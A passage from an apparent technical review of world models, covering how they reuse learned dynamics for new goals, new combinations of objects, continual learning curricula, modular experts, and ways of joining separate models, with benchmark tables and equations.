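A direct test would need only a simulator. Experimenters could show a trained model two boxes that differ only in colour, tell it once that the red one has a hole, and save whatever this correction changes. In a new session, without repeating the correction, they would ask the model to predict what happens to a ball in the red box, water in the red box and a ball in the blue box, then check each prediction against the simulator.

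## Experiments on reusing and combining what was learned

A world model may have to do something new even when its environment hasn't changed. It may have to serve a new goal, as when a robot whose recordings show balls going into boxes has to take a ball out. It may have to predict a new combination of familiar parts, such as a ball going into a drawer when the recordings show balls and drawers only separately. Or engineers may want to join two models, one that learned about drawers and one that learned about balls. A model that serves new goals well may still be impossible to join to another, so each ability needs its own evidence.

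### New goals in an unchanged world

A planner needs no retraining for a new goal, but its world model may have learned from recordings of people or programs that pursued a different one, and these show few of the actions that the new goal requires. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the worst case. Suppose the demonstrator always takes action π(z) in state z, and T(z, a) is the true next state. A predictor could then ignore the action it receives:

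F(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

It would make no errors on the recordings, but it would answer every interventional query with the result of the demonstrator's usual action.

Real networks can show a milder form of this fault. Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, substituted other actions and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less in situations where the demonstrators nearly always acted in the same way. In Push-T, for instance, an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it.

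Their benchmark creates eight variants of four simulated tasks by keeping the physics and changing the goals. A model trained on Push-T has to plan for Avoid-T, in which the agent moves to a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T the agent lays the block across the target to form a plus sign, and in Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the target. Statistical checks confirmed that the individual positions, angles and actions were familiar from training, so only their combinations were new or rare. As in LeWorldModel's own tests, each planning goal was a state 25 steps ahead in a recording, but these recordings were of the variants.

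The table gives success rates for three of the four tasks. The last column is for a predictor that received positions and angles from the simulator instead of images.

| Task | Type | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor given the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Training | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | Free space | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
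| Stack-T | Contact | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Anti-goal | Contact | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| Insert a peg | Training | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Move around the peg's target box | Free space | 28.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% | 92.0% |
| Pull the peg out | Contact | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| Move a cube | Training | 30.7% | 72.7% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Move the gripper only | Free space | 7.3% | 75.3% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
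| Grip the cube by its edges | Contact | 27.3% | 52.0% | 55.3% | 18.7% |

When the predictor received the physical state, success rose on every free-space variant in the table and fell on every contact variant. Two other predictor designs that received the state showed the same pattern. Poor vision therefore can't fully explain the failures.

The prediction errors mostly agree. For the predictor in the last column, the error over five simulator steps was 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but 476 times as large on Stack-T. The ratio for Stack-T is so large partly because the error on Push-T was tiny.

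The results do not include a planner with perfect predictions, so some of the differences in success may reflect how hard the goals are. When only the gripper moves, the cube has to stay where it is, which probably explains why success tripled in that case even though the predictor's error rose 14-fold.

Models that work from images also failed at some free-space goals, as LeWorldModel and DINO-WM did on Avoid-T. The Sensorimotor World Model, which also learns to infer the action taken between successive latent states, kept its success rate on Avoid-T but did worse than both on Stack-T. A new arrangement of familiar objects can produce an image unlike those the encoder was trained on, a difficulty that a predictor given the true state avoids.

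Nam and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why motion through free space should transfer more easily. When the household robot moves its hand through empty air, the hand's next position depends on its present position and the command, wherever the ball happens to be. A scene with the hand and ball in a new arrangement is then new as a whole, but the rule for the hand receives only familiar inputs. Suppose a model has learned such a local rule for each part k of the state, with an error of at most εₖ on familiar inputs. The error of the whole prediction is then at most

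√( ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K² )

however unusual the scene. Once the hand touches the ball, the rule for the ball depends on the exact arrangement of both, which may be the very thing that is new. The result also assumes that the model can tell free motion from contact and has learned the right local rules. Nam and colleagues do not claim that training on recordings ensures this.

### New combinations of familiar objects

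Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran an early controlled test of whether video generators can handle new combinations of objects. They simulated flat scenes in which objects fall and collide. Each video contained four of eight objects, which gives 70 possible sets, and they kept 10 for testing. Human reviewers judged 67 per cent of the generated test videos physically implausible when the model was trained on 600,000 videos, and 10 per cent when it was trained on 6 million.

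The full training data contained every pair of objects in the new sets, because any two of the eight objects appear together in 15 of the 70 sets and only 10 sets were missing. So the model never had to predict how two objects would behave together without having seen them in the same scene. The improvement still shows that more data can help a generator combine things it has learned.

More data did not help when speeds or sizes were outside the training range. For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model in that test had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the range and 0.427 outside it. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the most similar training example instead of learning a general rule.

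In another of their experiments, the model failed a simpler test of combination. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given the first frames of a red square could turn the square into a ball. It had seen both red objects and squares in training, but every red object had been a ball. In the experiment with eight objects, by contrast, the training data covered 60 of the 70 sets. How well a generator combines familiar parts may therefore depend heavily on how many combinations it has already seen.

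Later work gives better results for models that represent objects in three dimensions. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) presents 3DGSim, which was trained only on single objects hitting the ground. When the experimenters duplicated the objects, 3DGSim produced realistic collisions, while CosmosFT, the video model used for comparison, merged the objects into a single mass before they touched. The only evidence for this is examples from 3DGSim's developers. An earlier simulator, from *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024), was trained on scenes of ten objects, none of them spheres, and could then simulate 512 spheres falling into a bowl. The accuracy comparison stops at 140 spheres, and a rival trained on spheres made smaller errors. The 2026 survey *World Models* still concludes that video generators in general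 capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

### Using words to separate the parts

A designer can also divide the latent state so that each part corresponds to something that recurs across tasks. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the words of an instruction. In "push ball", one part of the latent state belongs to the verb and another to the object. Their system, WM3C, predicts each part cᵢ from its own word lᵢ, the whole previous latent state s and the previous action:

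cᵢ,ₜ ~ p(cᵢ,ₜ | lᵢ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Under certain assumptions, training can provably separate the parts correctly if each word slot takes enough different values. In a simulation, the model predicted the latent states of new combinations more accurately than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 did, without further training. This tests combination directly, but the simulation was built to match the proof's assumptions.

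The robot experiments are more realistic but less direct. Wang and Huang trained WM3C on 18 simulated manipulation tasks and tested it on nine others, seven of which recombined familiar verbs and objects. It trained for another 250,000 steps on each new task, with its encoder fixed and its dynamics and policy free to change. It reached higher success rates than DreamerV3 on the seven recombined tasks, but results were mixed on the two that included an unfamiliar part.

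The test therefore measures how quickly the model learns a new combination, not whether it can predict one immediately. The extra training makes sense because, as Wang and Huang explain, "open" means something different for a door than for a window. A model that has learned the verb and the object separately must still learn how they interact, which fits Nam and colleagues' finding about contact.

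### Six curricula that end in a combined task

In WM3C's experiments, a model learns many tasks at the same time before it meets a new one. A household robot is more likely to learn one task after another, and may lose earlier abilities as it goes. Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, from the University of Oxford, test reuse and forgetting together. They built six curricula for a simulated robot arm, each ending in a task that recombines the earlier ones:

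| Curriculum | Earlier tasks, in order | Final task |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Reach within each of three planes | Reach in all three dimensions |
| Grasp | Pick up a cube; place it | Pick up and place the cube |
| Bins | Move a cube from red to blue bin; yellow to blue; red to purple | Yellow to purple |
| Blocks | Pick and place a red block; a blue block | Stack the blocks |
| Drawer | Pick and place a cube; open a drawer | Open the drawer and put the cube inside |
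| Box | Pick and place a cube; close a box | Put the cube inside and close the box |

Reach and Grasp combine actions in a familiar scene. Bins and Blocks keep the actions roughly the same and combine objects with different appearances. The last two curricula combine both actions and objects.

Zhou and colleagues divide each system into a backbone, which encodes observations and predicts latent states, and small networks for rewards and actions. The backbone keeps learning throughout a curriculum of tasks. The researchers train new small networks for each task and save them afterwards, so any later drop in performance on that task must come from changes in the backbone.

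Two scores summarise the results. The forgetting score, which Zhou and colleagues call backward transfer, measures how much performance on earlier tasks falls after training on them ends, so lower is better. Forward transfer measures how fast the model learns the final task compared with learning it from scratch. Higher is better, and a negative score means the earlier tasks slowed learning. Both scores are calculated from returns, scaled so that 0 is failure and 100 is the performance of a scripted controller.

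They trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in four ways:

- Fine-tuning simply continues training on the new task.
- Experience replay mixes in 5 per cent of the data from every earlier task.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- PackNet freezes a quarter of the remaining free weights after each task.

Replay gave the best forward transfer, with about half as much forgetting as fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation made the final task slower to learn than starting from scratch. PackNet almost eliminated forgetting and still reused a fair amount of what it had learned, but each task uses up a quarter of the weights still free, leaving about 42 per cent (0.75³) after three tasks.

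Averaged over the four methods, the scores were:

| What the final task combines | DreamerV3, forgetting | DreamerV3, forward transfer | TD-MPC2, forgetting | TD-MPC2, forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5.94 | 21.56 | 32.15 | 16.76 |
| Appearances | 11.79 | 24.52 | 57.81 | −1.88 |
| Both | 30.12 | 15.54 | 68.68 | 1.54 |

DreamerV3 forgot less than TD-MPC2 and reused more of what it had learned. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to DreamerV3's training, which, unlike TD-MPC2's, includes reconstructing images. Forgetting was worse when appearances changed, probably because such changes affect the encoder and therefore everything it passes to the predictor. Each row covers only two curricula, so the order of difficulty is tentative.

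### A modular model and its encoder

Zhou and colleagues also tested a modular model, Prismatic World Model, which extends TD-MPC2. Its predictor consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router that weights each expert's output. For each new task, they froze the existing experts and added three new ones, and the router could still use all of them.

The encoder remained a problem. If it changes with each task, the frozen experts receive latent states that no longer mean what they did. To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues trained an encoder beforehand, froze it, and gave the same one to both models. Averaged over the six curricula, the results were:

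| Model with the frozen encoder | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Modular model | 3.85 | 36.18 |
| TD-MPC2 with fine-tuning | 34.97 | 38.11 |

The modular model forgot far less than the other model but reused its knowledge no better. It also gained experts with each task, and the two models did not have equal numbers of weights.

The encoder had trained on expert demonstrations of all the tasks, including the final ones, which a robot learning one task at a time would not have. Its training data therefore already showed cubes going into drawers, when the rest of the model had trained only on cubes and drawers separately. With an ordinary encoder that learned during the curriculum, the modular model lost its advantage and did about as well as TD-MPC2. The result supports the narrower claim that separate experts prevent forgetting in the predictor when something else keeps the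 latent state stable.

Zhou and colleagues switched off some of the model's experts to test whether it used the old ones on the final task. In the Bins curriculum, the old experts alone performed almost as well as the full model. In Reach and Drawer, they kept a substantial part of the return, although their predictions became less accurate. The new experts alone did poorly across the curricula. The model also did much worse when all experts were weighted equally than when it used the learned weights.

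The final task therefore uses old experts. The new experts might still have been able to learn it alone, because they trained alongside the old ones and so did not need to duplicate them. Using old experts did not make learning faster than in TD-MPC2, which has no separate experts.

In some curricula, the router's weights also reflect what the tasks have in common. When the model learned to move a cube from the red bin to the purple one, the weight on experts from the red-to-blue task rose by 20%. The weight on experts from the yellow-to-blue task, which shares neither bin, fell to 0.57 times its earlier value. This pattern did not appear in Blocks, Drawer or Box, where the robot has to do one thing and then another. The router sets its weights once for the whole task, so it can't give more weight to the drawer experts first and the cube experts afterwards.

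### Multiplying and chaining predictions

All of these models learn within a single training programme. Joining separate models requires a rule for combining their predictions, and one option is to multiply them. If model i gives the next observation o the probability pᵢ(o), the combined prediction is

p(o) ∝ p₁(o)^θ₁ × p₂(o)^θ₂ × …

where θᵢ is the weight of model i and the result is rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A model with no information about some aspect of the scene gives all its outcomes equal probability and so leaves the others' predictions unchanged.

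In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a world model for Atari games this way. Its parts are short programs that a language model writes from brief stretches of play. One program might encode the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left. The system then fits a weight to each program and deletes those whose weight is too low.

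The system was tested on rearranged games, including a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with more enemies and ladders. It received no demonstrations of these versions, though it could refine its programs over up to 3,000 steps of play. In Pong it averaged −12.3 on the original and −13.7 on the rearranged version, compared with about −20 for random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, its planner collected the key in 5 of 9 attempts on the original and 4 of 9 on the rearranged version. The rules evidently carried over to new arrangements, though the Pong agent still usually lost.

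But the parts were not independent models. The language model wrote all of them from one shared record of play, which began with a short demonstration and grew as the agent acted. The system fitted their weights together, and every part read the same list of objects from a detector that the researchers had adapted to each game. The parts were also programs, not neural networks, although Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that a neural network can be divided into parts too.

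Two systems from 2024 apply a similar idea to video. RoboDreamer splits an instruction into phrases and combines the predictions for each phrase, while COMBO combines predictions for the actions of several agents in one scene. Both use diffusion models, in which multiplying probabilities roughly corresponds to adding the changes each prediction would make to the noisy picture. Each combines predictions from a single system, so neither tests whether separately trained models can work together.

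Multiplication can also count the same knowledge twice. Suppose two models each give a 90 per cent chance that a ball stays in its box, and both learned this from the same kind of footage. Multiplying their predictions with equal weights gives

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.988

The combined model is much more confident, although it has no new evidence. Fitting the weights on further data can correct this, but the combination then involves joint training.

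Chaining avoids this problem by passing the output of one model to the next. A drawer model predicts the open drawer, and a ball model starts from that state and predicts where the ball goes. But two latent states seldom use the same code, even if the networks have the same design. Suppose R rotates every latent state of a model such as LeWorldModel, and the predictor changes to match:

E′(o) = R E(o)

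F′(z, a) = R F(R⁻¹z, a)

Rotating the latent space preserves distances, so it changes neither the prediction error nor the penalty that pushes latent states towards an evenly spread Gaussian. Training therefore does not push two models towards the same coordinates, and the latent state that represents an open drawer in one model may be meaningless in the other. WM3C's guarantee has a similar gap, because it determines each part of the latent state only up to a reversible transformation.

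### What a fair test of joining would need

A fair test of joining two independent world models would have to meet at least four conditions:

1. The models learn from separate recordings, one set with drawers and the other with balls, and nobody trains them together afterwards.
2. They exchange predictions through a shared state, such as a list of objects with positions and velocities. If they need a translator between latent states, the experimenters fit it on scenes that do not show the combination.
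3. No training data show a ball going into a drawer, including the data for any shared encoder.
4. The experimenters test the joined model before it practises the combined task. They compare it with each model alone, with one model trained on both sets of recordings, and with the true simulator.

None of the systems discussed here meets all four conditions, but the Oxford benchmark could come close with some changes. Experimenters would train one set of experts on cubes and another on drawers in separate runs, using the same frozen encoder, which must not have been trained on the combined task. They would then combine both sets under a router that can change its weights from moment to moment. The most informative queries would concern contact between the two objects, such as whether the cube slides when the drawer shuts, because neither set of experts would have been trained on examples of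 it.
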